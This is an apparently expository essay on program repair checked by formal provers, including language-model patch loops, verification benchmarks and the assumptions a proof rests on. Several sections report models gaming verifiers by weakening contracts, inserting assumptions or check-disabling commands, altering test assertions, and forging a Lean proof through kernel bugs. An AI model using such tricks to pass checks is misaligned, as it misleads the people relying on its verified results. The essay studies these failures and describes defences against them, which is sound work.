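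Pei and colleagues ran AutoFix on 204 faults in about 73,000 lines of code, from a professionally written library and three student projects. It produced valid fixes for 86 faults and proper ones for 51. In principle, "proper" is the stricter standard, requiring a fix to satisfy a complete specification of the routine's behaviour. Most of the routines had no such specification, so the researchers judged the fixes by reading comments, documentation and the code that called the routines. AutoFix produced proper fixes for 29 of 81 violated preconditions, but only 2 of 49 violated postconditions.

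By these counts, 59% of the faults with a valid AutoFix repair also had a proper one, compared with 45% for Proof2Fix. This comparison is too loose to show that tests are the better check. The programs and faults differ, and AutoFix in this experiment took the contracts as correct, so it could not obtain a valid fix by weakening them. That restriction also limited what AutoFix could repair. Of the 118 faults it could not fix, 50 involved wrong or incomplete contracts.

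Tests are a poor filter for repairs. In *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues ran AutoFix and three other repair tools on short, faulty programs by students, then searched the repaired versions for inputs that broke a formal contract. In general, the tools were significantly more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. Adding tests did not reliably solve the problem. One tool produced four patches for a routine that splits a number into its digits. With about a thousand more tests in the suite, it produced only two, and both were incorrect.

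Huang and colleagues name three tools that replaced tests with a formal check before Proof2Fix did. Those tools repaired particular classes of fault, such as memory errors, whereas Proof2Fix can in principle attempt to repair any fault that makes a proof fail.

### What "guaranteed to be correct" covers

Huang and colleagues write that Proof2Fix's fixes are "guaranteed to be correct", which no test-based approach can match. The 2026 review repeats the guarantee. The claim is defensible if "correct" means that the program meets its contract, provided the prover and its assumptions can be trusted. But a valid fix is not always a proper one, so the guarantee does not extend to removing the bug and making the program do what its programmers wanted. For 36 of the 66 "fixed" failures, the researchers themselves would not use any of the accepted fixes.

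The guarantee is most useful when a fix changes only the body of a routine, because the contract then stays as the programmer wrote it. For increase_hours, the guarantee is an advantage over AutoFix, whose random tests might never include hours = 23.

If the fix changes the contract, the proof shows that the program satisfies a contract the tool adjusted to make the proof succeed, so someone still has to decide whether the adjustment is acceptable. Huang and colleagues sensibly treat the rejected fixes as debugging aids, since a proposed precondition of hours ≠ 23 shows a programmer where to look. But the programmer has to recognise it as a clue and not adopt it as a repair. Proof2Fix also does not yet rank the five or so valid fixes it typically finds.

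Proof2Fix needs a little over a minute to produce five fixes, but reviewing them could take much longer. Pei and colleagues report that one of the researchers needed three to six minutes to understand and assess each valid AutoFix repair. At that rate, five fixes would take 15 to 30 minutes, although fixes to the small programs in the Proof2Fix experiment may well be quicker to review.

Keeping the contract fixed stops a repair from passing by weakening the contract, but it doesn't supply missing requirements. AutoFix's repair of move_item is correct because it puts the element in the right place. The contract doesn't mention that place, and a body that did nothing would also satisfy it.

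## When a language model proposes the patch

Proof2Fix builds its candidate patches from a handful of templates, whereas a code model can write anything the programming language allows. The rest of the procedure can stay the same. When a proof fails, a script puts the routine, its contract, the violated clause and the counterexample into a prompt. The model returns a new version, and the prover checks it. These steps repeat until a proof succeeds or the attempt limit is reached.

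For increase_hours, the prompt would explain that hours is 23 before the call and 24 after it, and that the postcondition requires 0. Suppose the model's first patch adds a branch that sets hours to 1 when it is 23. The proof fails again, with 23 as the starting value and 1 as the result. On the second attempt, the model removes the conditional and writes:

```
hours := (hours + 1) mod 24
```

Substituting this into the postcondition makes its two sides identical. The remainder after division by 24 is always between 0 and 23, so the class invariant also holds and the proof succeeds. Proof2Fix would not find this version because none of its replacement instructions for integers uses a remainder.

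### Why the proof does not depend on the author

For a patched body b, the prover asks the solver for values that satisfy

P and not wp(b, Q)

P and Q come from the contract, and b comes from the patch. The formula contains nothing about who wrote b or how many attempts it took. If the solver returns "unsat", b cannot break the contract from any permitted starting state. This holds whether b came from a template, an experienced programmer or a model trained to insert bugs.

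The validity of the proof doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the patch. The model may have misread the counterexample, the counterexample may have been spurious, and the model's explanation may be nonsense. These mistakes affect which patch the prover receives, but they can't turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The model can also safely write loop invariants and variants, because the prover has to prove them, and the proof fails if one is false. This doesn't apply to annotations that the prover assumes without proof.

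The argument depends on a fixed contract. If the model adds the precondition hours ≠ 23, the solver receives a different formula, and "unsat" no longer shows that the patch meets the original contract. The contract should also be written before the patch, or someone could simply describe what the patch does and call that the requirement. Telling the model not to change the contract is not enough, so the script that runs the loop should keep its own copy, take only the body of the routine from the model's answer, and combine the two before calling the prover.

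A good track record does not replace this check. Meyer repeats Dijkstra's calculation that if each of 1,000 modules independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 37%. For 5,000 modules, it is below 1%. A better model raises the 99.9%, but a proof of each module removes the need to rely on that figure, at least for the faults that the contracts cover.

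### What does change

We can list in advance every kind of edit that Proof2Fix might make. A code model can replace the whole algorithm, call other routines or change unexpected files, so predicting what a bad patch will look like is much harder.

Models also make it easy to try again. Suppose a wrong patch has a 1% chance of passing a test suite. If a model submits 100 wrong patches and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%. With a sound prover and a contract that captures everything people want, no wrong patch will pass, however many the model submits. If the contract is only partial, each new patch is another chance to satisfy it in a way that nobody wanted.

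The model may also change text that it was supposed to leave alone. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports that SpecGen, a tool that uses a language model to add annotations to C code, changed the code itself in two real-world projects, Contiki and Atomthreads. The researchers had to treat those verification tasks as invalid, because a proof about the altered code would not apply to the original.

Other edits would make a proof trivial. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, list several that their scripts look for, such as replacing a postcondition with "true" or inserting a command that switches off the proof check. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one block of its answer and close it in a later one, so that the prover would ignore the contract in between. No model did this. Their main defence is to rebuild the file from the original template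 for every attempt, inserting only the blocks the model was asked to write.

### Repairs checked up to a bound

*A New Era in Software Security*, by Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, presents ESBMC-AI, a loop of this kind for C programs. When the bounded model checker ESBMC finds an error, ESBMC-AI sends a language model the program, the violated property, the line number and the sequence of states leading to the error. ESBMC then checks the version that the model returns.

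Their first example sets x to 77, y to x cubed and z to y squared. This makes y 456,533, and z should be about 208 billion, but an ordinary 32-bit integer in C can only hold values up to about 2.1 billion. GPT-3.5 calculated roughly the right size for z but said it would fit. After ESBMC's report of an overflow in the calculation of z was given to the model, it changed y and z to a 64-bit type, and ESBMC accepted the new program.

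Nobody wrote a contract for this program, so ESBMC looks for errors that would be faults in almost any C program, including arithmetic overflow, division by zero, reading outside an array and using an invalid pointer. Not having to write a contract saves a lot of work, but a program that does nothing would pass these checks. Tihanyi and colleagues therefore had at least three human experts review each patch in their manual evaluation, partly to check whether it preserved the program's behavior.

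ESBMC's answer is also limited to a certain number of steps. To check a program up to a bound k, it builds the formula

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

I(s₁) means s₁ is a possible starting state, each T means the program can go from one state to the next, and φ means a state satisfies the property being checked. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's values describe a run that violates the property. If it is unsatisfiable, no run violates the property within the first k states, but a violation could still occur in the next state.

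The checker replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. Suppose a loop stores incoming characters in an array with 80 places and never checks whether the array is full. The first 80 passes stay within the array, and the 81st writes outside it. A checker that unrolls the loop 80 times reports no error. It can also add an unwinding assertion, which fails if the loop could continue beyond the last copy. If that assertion holds for every loop, no run needs more passes than were checked, so the bounded result covers every run of the program.

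In the repair experiment, ESBMC unrolled each loop only once, with unwinding assertions turned off and a time limit of ten seconds. Tihanyi and colleagues wanted a check fast enough to run while a programmer was working. But they had found the faults with a much deeper check, which had no limit on k and ran for up to 500 seconds per program. A patch could therefore pass because the fault appeared only after a loop's first iteration, so the human review matters more than it might seem.

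The programs came from FormAI, a collection of C programs written by language models. With GPT-4o as the repair model, the results after one attempt were:

| Fault | Programs | Patch passed | Patch failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array index too low | 182 | 174 | 4 | 4 |
| Buffer overflow when reading a file (fscanf) | 241 | 220 | 13 | 8 |
| Buffer overflow when reading input (scanf) | 175 | 160 | 8 | 7 |
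| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 8 | 10 |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 40 | 5 |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 16 | 5 |
| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 83 | 13 |
| Array index too high | 117 | 48 | 65 | 4 |
| Total | 1,337 | 1,044 | 237 | 56 |

GPT-4o repaired 96% of the programs in which an array index could be too low, but only 41% of those in which it could be too high. The low indices usually came from code that didn't check whether it had read any input, and a simple "if" fixes that. For the high indices, models often just added 1 to the limit. In one program, ESBMC reported that an index might not stay below 80 and, after the patch, that it might not stay below 81.

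Language models fixed 80–90% of the faults with ESBMC's output, but only about 31–37% without it. (The 80–90% range must leave out the harder categories, since the overall rate in the table is 78%.) Much of this gain may come from telling the model where to look rather than from the counterexamples, because ESBMC's output also includes the line number and the type of error. With ExVerus, counterexamples alone added little to ordinary error messages.

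ESBMC can also prove some properties for runs of any length, using k-induction. It checks that no error occurs in the first k steps, then that any k error-free steps in a row must be followed by another error-free step. The second check often fails without a suitable loop invariant. In the survey *ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), who include the tool's lead developer, describe a system in which a language model proposes invariants and ESBMC keeps only those it can prove. They also report that Lemur, which combines a language model with a verifier, solved 25 of 47 hard verification problems, while ESBMC alone solved one.

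BMC-Agent uses a similar division of labour, which Sun and colleagues summarise as "agents propose, solvers verify". Dantas and colleagues warn that passing ESBMC-AI's check does not show that a repair is correct for everything the program is meant to do.

### Programmers with and without a model

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, studied a version of the loop that included people. They gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty Eiffel classes, using AutoProof to check their work. Ten could consult GPT-4o mini, and the other 15 worked without AI. Many of the faults were simple, such as a calculator that added when it should have subtracted. In one task the fault was a precondition that let a clock's hour be 24, so participants had to be allowed to edit contracts as well as code.

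The group without AI solved more tasks, with a higher minimum, median and maximum. It also submitted fewer incorrect solutions. Nobody with access to GPT-4o mini solved the hardest task, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted array. Novice programmers did better with the model, but experienced ones did somewhat better without it.

Recordings of the sessions showed one reason for this, which Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The model suggests a plausible but wrong repair, AutoProof rejects it, and the programmer keeps asking for improvements to an idea that cannot work. In another case, the right repair was in a long list of suggestions, but the participant got frustrated and gave up before reaching it. AutoProof worked as intended in these cases by rejecting the bad repairs, but the programmers lost time.

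Only 44% of the prompts included output from AutoProof or the compiler, so the model often did not have the error message. The most successful participants gave the model both the code and the prover's output, then adapted its suggestions instead of pasting them in.

This study is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o mini was a small model released in 2024, and the groups were so small that Huang and colleagues did not attempt a detailed statistical analysis. Meyer, one of the researchers, has since argued that hallucination loops seem to be an essential feature of modern AI rather than a temporary problem. Models still make wrong suggestions, but they now complete many much harder proof tasks.

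### Writing code and proofs for a given contract

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for a task in which the model receives a formal contract and must write both the code and its proof. Their benchmark covers Dafny, Verus and Lean. Lean doesn't normally rely on an SMT solver, but checks each step of a proof that has been written out explicitly. In most cases a model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

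Together, the nine models tested solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model was Claude Opus 4.1 in Dafny, with 68%, and GPT-5 in Verus and Lean, with 31% and 18%. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size integers, so the proof has to rule out overflow, whereas Dafny's integers have no size limit.

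In a separate experiment on one set of tasks, adding a natural-language description did not significantly improve the results. This makes sense because the prover checks only the formal contract, so a model can succeed without being told what people want beyond it. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the contracts too weak.

Models are better at completing a proof when the code already exists. DafnyBench removes the loop invariants and other hints from working Dafny programs and asks a model to restore them. The best result was 68% in June 2024, and just over a year later Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that this benchmark tests fairly local repairs to proofs, not whether a model can repair a contract or work across a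 large project.

The 2025 results for Lean, in particular, are a poor guide to what models can do now. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof, as reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

Success on programs still depends heavily on the task. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests models on classical algorithms, including graph algorithms and advanced data structures. With eight rounds of repair, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% of the problems in Dafny and 12% in each of Verus and Lean. The benchmark also checks whether a verified solution follows the instructions, because some models produce solutions that pass the verifier without doing so. For Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny, this check reduced the success rate by about 15%.

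Even a genuine proof can leave out an important property, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) tests an agent on programming-contest problems with formal contracts. The agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. The researchers translated these solutions into Python and ran the contest's original tests. Only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed because of a wrong answer, but those that ran out of time may not have finished giving their answers. The translation may also explain some of the slowness.

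*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single routines to whole projects. The researchers translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, with 2,705 formal specifications in total. For each project, the agent has to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The grader copies the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so edits to the specifications have no effect. It also rejects proofs that rely on unapproved axioms. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. Ten could not be completed by any agent, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proofs.

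When agents could choose their own code, they sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. This is legitimate if the specifications include everything that matters. On the harder projects, a change in one place often broke proofs elsewhere. Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy. These proofs revealed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They also let an agent stop trying new patches when the contract is at fault.

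The newest results come from *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026), which uses six existing Verus projects. The code and contracts stay fixed, and the agent must supply missing parts of the proof. At the easiest level of a task, only one supporting lemma (an intermediate result) needs a proof. Later levels remove more, until the agent must prove the main result without any of the original lemmas. A separate check rejects submissions that change the code, weaken a specification or use unsound shortcuts.

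GPT-6 Sol solved the final level of 52 of 60 sampled tasks with a budget of $5 per attempt. Yet Silva and colleagues estimate that it can reliably solve only 35% of the levels, meaning in more than half of its attempts. The two figures differ so much because a few tasks are extremely long. One has 894 levels, while a typical task in most of the projects has three to five. GPT-6 Sol failed mostly on the longer tasks, which count for more when the score is based on levels.

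For comparison, Silva and colleagues cite a 93.9% result for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on VeruSAGE-Bench, at an average cost of $13.65 per task. That benchmark uses many of the same projects but gives the agent the supporting lemmas it needs, and finding those lemmas is a large part of the work in a real project. GPT-6 Sol rarely rediscovered the original lemmas. It usually divided the proof differently, and Verus accepted the result.

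## What a successful proof assumes

A successful proof's guarantees about the running program depend on conditions outside the proof. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems but calls none "bug-free", because each proof shows only that one program meets one specification under certain hypotheses.

Written out in full, the certificate for a patch is a conditional sentence:

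A successful proof guarantees that every call that satisfies the precondition will, if it finishes, satisfy the postcondition. This guarantee assumes that every routine the patch calls meets its contract, every axiom about library code is true, the prover's model of the programming language is accurate, the verified code is the code that runs, and the solver, prover and compiler make no mistakes.

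The trusted base is everything in that sentence that is unproved but must be correct for the conclusion to hold. It does not include the code model that wrote the patch. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call the possibility that a checker passes a program that breaks its own stated requirements the "evaluation gap". A sound proof closes that gap if the trusted base is correct, but leaves the "model gap", the difference between the environment the proof assumes and the one where the program runs.

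### Called routines and library functions

A prover relies on the contracts of called routines, so a contract that nobody has proved works as an axiom. Suppose a Java program stores items in n buckets, numbered 0 to n - 1, and chooses the bucket from a 32-bit integer called a hash:

```
requires  n > 0
index = hash % n
ensures   0 <= index < n
```

In Java, the remainder takes the sign of the number being divided. A hash of -17 with ten buckets therefore gives -7, and the program crashes. A code model proposes this patch:

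```
index = abs(hash) % n
```

The prover needs a specification of the library function abs, so someone supplies the axiom that abs(x) is never negative. The solver then looks for a non-negative number whose remainder after division by n lies outside the range 0 to n - 1. No such number exists, so the solver returns "unsat" and the prover accepts the patch.

The axiom is false for exactly one value, -2,147,483,648. The largest 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, so this value has no positive counterpart, and Java's abs returns it unchanged. With ten buckets, the patched code then computes -8 and crashes as before, but much more rarely. If the axiom excluded that value, the solver would return it as a counterexample. A correct patch takes the remainder first, as in abs(hash % n), because the remainder is always small enough for abs to work.

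Testing the axiom on a million random integers would almost certainly miss the exception, but including the smallest and largest integers would reveal it. Each axiom therefore needs tests against the real function at extreme values.

A false axiom can do much more damage if it contradicts another fact the prover uses. Suppose the prover also has the true statement that abs returns -2,147,483,648 for that input. No values satisfy both statements, so any formula that contains them is unsatisfiable, and the prover could accept any patch.

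Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a real contradiction of this kind in Lean. For a one-byte slice at an enormous position in a string, the logical definition of Lean's string-slicing function gave the empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. Lean lets proofs use the results of compiled code, so the researchers could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that they derived Fermat's Last Theorem. The developers have since fixed the function. Anyone who checked which axioms the proof used could also have spotted the trick, because Lean listed an extra axiom for the compiled computation. Lean now gives every such computation its own named axiom.

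Verified systems have also failed because of false assumptions about library code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined Verdi, which keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement. Verdi's code for receiving requests assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. When the call returned only part of it, the server crashed.

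The precondition creates a similar problem, because a proof covers only calls that satisfy it, and data from outside the program may not. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to Shaw's summary of the company's initial analysis in *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), CrowdStrike had validated the code months earlier and released only data that night. CrowdStrike had not proved its code correct, but a proof that assumed well-formed files would not have covered the faulty one. The program has to check the precondition itself wherever unverified code or outside data can reach the routine.

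### The prover's model of the language

Integer overflow is the easiest mismatch to show. A routine that searches a sorted array often computes the middle of a range as (low + high) / 2. With low at 1.5 billion and high at 2 billion, the sum is too large for a 32-bit integer. In Java it wraps to a negative number, and the search tries to read outside the array. A proof using Dafny's unlimited integers would miss this. If the variables are declared with a fixed size, the prover checks every addition for overflow, and low + (high - low) / 2 passes.

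Aliasing means that two names refer to the same object, as in the bank transfer from an account to itself. If the prover's model assumes that the two accounts are different, the prover will never find that counterexample. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* how VeriFast, a prover for C, makes this assumption explicit. Its contracts use an operator that joins two descriptions of memory and requires them to cover separate locations. At every verified call, VeriFast checks that the locations are separate. Unverified callers can still pass the same object twice, so the routine may need a run-time check.

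A proof can miss exceptions when its model leaves out some of the ways a program can stop. Many proofs assume, for example, that memory never runs out. Fonseca and colleagues found that a Verdi server could crash by using up its stack, the memory that holds data for calls in progress. The proof didn't cover how much stack the program needed. Tests with large inputs and little memory can expose such faults.

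Concurrency can invalidate a proof because other code may change the data while a routine runs. Suppose two threads call increase_hours when the clock shows 5. Both read 5 and both write 6, so the clock advances one hour instead of two. A prover that assumes one thread at a time would still accept the routine. Either the program must use a lock to enforce that assumption, or the prover must support concurrency, as VeriFast does.

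### Code that never finishes

Some proofs establish only partial correctness, which means that the postcondition holds if the routine finishes. For example, if a patch deletes both lines inside the loop of max, every proof obligation for partial correctness still succeeds. The invariant holds before the first pass, a pass that does nothing preserves it, and the invariant and exit condition together imply the postcondition. But the loop runs forever on any array with two or more elements.

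Checking the variant reveals this error, because the number of elements still to examine never shrinks. A certificate should therefore include a proof of termination for every loop and recursive routine, or state clearly that it has none. Servers are meant to run indefinitely, so the corresponding property for them is that every request eventually gets an answer. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar, a second system that Fonseca and colleagues studied, were not meant to cover this property. Nine of the 11 faults that the researchers found in the unverified code around the two systems made servers crash or hang.

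### From production code to verified code

Most production code is not in a language that a prover accepts, so someone has to translate it. In Dafny, the remainder is never negative, so -17 % 10 is 3. If someone copies the original bucket calculation from Java into Dafny, symbol for symbol, the Dafny program is correct and the proof succeeds without any patch, but the Java program still crashes.

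One remedy is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, did this when it rewrote a C video-descriptor parser in Rust. The C version had contained two memory errors of the same kind, sixteen years apart. After the comparison, the company set out to prove that the Rust code was free of such errors. The comparison can still miss a difference on an untested input.

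Another remedy is to deploy code generated from the verified version. Amazon Web Services did this when it replaced the engine that decides who may access what in its cloud. According to *Formally verified cloud scale authorization*, the work took four years. Specification, proofs and implementation took only a third of the effort. The rest was split evenly between compilation and the testing and validation needed before deployment.

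The gap between what was proved and the code that runs is wider when the proof covers only a design. Raft, a method for keeping servers in agreement, has many implementations. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that the formal specification helps confirm the core design, but that each implementation is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis has an interest in this conclusion because it sells testing, but the Dafny example also shows that even one copied symbol can change a program's meaning.

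### Solver, prover and compiler

A proof in AutoProof depends on AutoProof, Boogie and Z3, and a fault in any of them could make a proof succeed when it should fail. Huang and colleagues' survey traces such dependencies for Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running virtual machines. Its proof relied on a prover called VCC, which used Boogie and Z3, and all three ran on Windows. Neither the tools nor Windows had been fully verified. For the cryptographic library HACL*, the survey lists only the library itself and an optional compiler, CompCert, as verified.

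The worst tool fault that Fonseca and colleagues found was in a much simpler component, the build tool that came with IronFleet, the third system they studied. The build tool ran Dafny on each file and read the printed results. If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary with no errors listed, followed by a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false", and built an executable from it. Z3 crashed because the package combined a 64-bit copy of it with 32-bit libraries.

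Fonseca and colleagues recommend running sanity checks in the same environment as the real proof. For example, the script can first submit a program that must fail and stop if the prover accepts it. The script should also treat a crash, a timeout or missing output as a failure. Both precautions could miss a subtle error in Z3's reasoning, which a second solver might catch. Ordinary tests of the finished executable help check the compiler because they run the machine code, which the proof doesn't cover.

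### Passing without the intended proof

Provers let users assume a fact without proving it, which is useful while a proof is incomplete. If a code model inserts "assume hours ≠ 23" at the start of the faulty increase_hours, the proof succeeds, just as it did with the extra precondition, but the contract looks unchanged. An admitted lemma, which the prover accepts without a proof, carries the same risk.

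This can happen without any intention to cheat. Furia and colleagues asked nine groups of students to verify sorting algorithms. Three groups relied on an "obviously" true lemma that they could not prove, and the researchers still counted their proofs as successful. That is generous but reasonable in a course. An unproved lemma in a patch's proof should be listed as an assumption, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

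Three of the nine groups also wrote contradictory specifications. One specification required that no other object own the array to be sorted, although the class invariant already made the list object its owner. No call could satisfy both conditions, so AutoProof accepted the routine without checking anything useful. Two groups' contradictions were isolated and fixable, but the third group's were too widespread to repair.

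The first defence is still a contract that the model cannot edit, but the script should also reject assumptions, admitted lemmas and commands that turn off checking. If the prover can list a proof's unproved dependencies, that list is more reliable than a text search, which may miss an axiom imported from another file.

The remaining danger is that the assumptions contradict each other, so the proof needs a vacuity check. Proof2Fix puts "check False" at the start of a routine, and Boogie has a similar feature called a smoke test. The same assertion should also follow each call and each assumption, because a false axiom may cause a contradiction only after one of them. If the prover can prove "false" at one of these points, either no execution reaches it or the assumptions contradict each other.

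Failing to prove "false" is weaker evidence, because the solver may have missed a contradiction. One real call that satisfies the precondition shows that the precondition is not contradictory, so it is worth keeping a few ordinary tests with the proof. Rute (2025) wrote in a discussion among Lean users that models had only rarely exploited contradictory declarations or other quirks to make a proof look believable, but that this could happen more often.

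Some measured success rates have counted answers that altered the task. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open models C programs containing assertions to prove. The models had to add contracts and loop invariants without changing the code or the assertions. Some answers passed the prover only after such changes, so the researchers compared the code's structure before and after and checked that every original assertion remained.

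Every model altered some of the programs, and excluding the altered answers reduced measured accuracy by about 20% in relative terms. On the older programs in the benchmark, average first-attempt success fell from 38% to 31% for the six models with a reasoning mode and from 24% to 18% for the nine without one.

Not all of these changes were attempts to get around the prover. One turned a variable into a named constant, which did not affect the result. Another replaced the assertion that every array element was zero with one that allowed a 1 at positions above 16 million. The array had fewer than 100,000 elements, so the new assertion required the same thing, although Xu and colleagues present the change as cheating. The 20% therefore measures how often models broke the rules of the task, and the share of false proofs may be smaller. Rejecting every unauthorised change is still sensible, because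 the harmless ones are hard to identify automatically.

Fan and colleagues found a similar problem when models added VeriFast annotations to 303 C functions. The models preserved the behaviour of the code in 91% of cases and the meaning of the contracts in 92%. In the remaining cases, a successful proof could have been about a different program or a different requirement.

### Solver answers and small kernels

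When the solver answers "unsat", a prover such as Dafny normally gets only that answer, without a record of the reasoning that another program could check. In Lean, a language model or an automated procedure can search for a proof in any way, but it must produce every logical step, and a small program called the kernel checks them all. If the search produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

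*An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) describes a large computer search that produces a certificate, which a separate checker then verifies. The researchers proved the checker correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small kernel. Readers don't have to trust the search program or the checker's code, but they still have to trust Isabelle and the formal statement of the problem. Some SMT solvers can also write out their proofs for separate checking. Readers would then no longer have to trust the solver, but they would still have to trust the translation from program to formula.

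A small kernel can still contain mistakes. Patrick Hulin found one in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed it on 22 July 2026. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it and reported no extra axioms. An independently written checker called nanoda accepted it too.

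The forged proof passed both Lean's kernel and a second checker, nanoda, by exploiting an unrelated fault in each. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier. An up-to-date copy would therefore have rejected the proof. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, took the forgery as evidence that checking a proof a second time had not been enough, but the case supports using several checkers and keeping them current. Lean has recommended the latest nanoda to anyone who needs to guard against malicious proofs.

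The forgery also needed a program that ran inside Lean and was designed to exploit the fault. An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger it. The risk is greater when a model makes many attempts aimed only at passing the checker. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, has said that such exploits will keep happening.

For most patches, a false axiom or a mistranslation is probably a more immediate danger than a bug in Z3 or Lean's kernel. A kernel-checked proof about abs(hash) % n would be just as wrong if it used the same false axiom about abs.

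### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in the three distributed systems. They found 16, but none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the protocols to the network and disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. Comparable unverified systems had many known protocol faults. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the proofs prevented faults in the parts of the systems they covered.

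*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that the reported bugs in CompCert, a verified C compiler, lay in the specification or in parts the developers had trusted without proof. Most were in the compiler's last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions.

A 2026 case involved lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents had both written and proved. One of its main theorems states that decompressing compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which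 no proof covered, by declaring an enormous size for its contents.

Lean's safe arrays and type system prevent many memory errors even in programs without proofs, so the theorems don't fully explain the clean result. The test was also better at finding crashes than wrong output. Still, both faults were outside what the agents had proved.

One of the faults in IronFleet was in its specification, which did not cover duplicate requests. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice, and the server contained code to avoid executing it again. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this gap, and they added a comment to make it clear.

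## Wrong patches that a partial contract accepts

Any program that met IronFleet's specification would have passed verification, not just the version that Fonseca and colleagues altered. We can therefore think of a contract as the set of programs that satisfy it, and a proof shows that a patch belongs to that set. If the contract is partial, the set also contains programs that nobody wants, and the prover accepts those too.

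For a routine that only returns a result, we can describe the set one input at a time. If Q is the postcondition, the outputs that the contract allows for an input x are

A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }

A program belongs to the set if it finishes and returns a member of A(x) for every x that satisfies the precondition. For the array [3, 7, 5], the full contract of max allows only 7. If the contract omits the clause that some element equals the result, it allows 7 and every larger integer. If it instead omits the clause that no element exceeds the result, it allows 3, 7 and 5.

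### Two wrong versions of max

Suppose the postcondition requires only that no element exceeds the result. A code model could replace the whole body of max with

```
result := MAX_INT
```

where MAX_INT is the largest integer the machine can store. Writing MAX_INT for the result in the postcondition gives "no element of a exceeds MAX_INT", which is true of every array of machine integers. The prover sends the solver the negation:

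a has at least one element, and some element of a exceeds MAX_INT

No array satisfies this, so the solver returns "unsat" and the prover accepts the patch.

If the postcondition requires only that some element equals the result, the body can be result := a[1]. The same substitution gives "some element of a equals a[1]", which is true because a[1] is itself an element. Only a non-empty array in which no element equals a[1] would satisfy the negation, and no such array exists.

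Both programs give the wrong answer on [3, 7, 5], but neither has a counterexample, because neither breaks its contract. A better solver, a longer time limit or a proof checked by a small kernel would make no difference. Under the full contract, the solver can refute the first program with the array [0] and the second with [0, 1].

The wrong versions are also easier to prove. They have no loop, so they need no invariant or variant, whereas the correct version needs both. A model that writes good code but poor invariants may therefore get the wrong version accepted first.

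Even experts can overlook a missing requirement. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a routine that finds the common elements of two arrays. The contract requires every element of the result to appear in both arrays, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it strong, but a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because both clauses restrict only the elements in the result. The fix is to require a value to be in the result if *and only if* it is in both arrays.

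### Asking the solver about the contract

A solver can help find such gaps if we ask it about the contract instead of the patch. The question is whether the contract allows two different outputs for the same input:

P(x) and Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) and y₁ ≠ y₂

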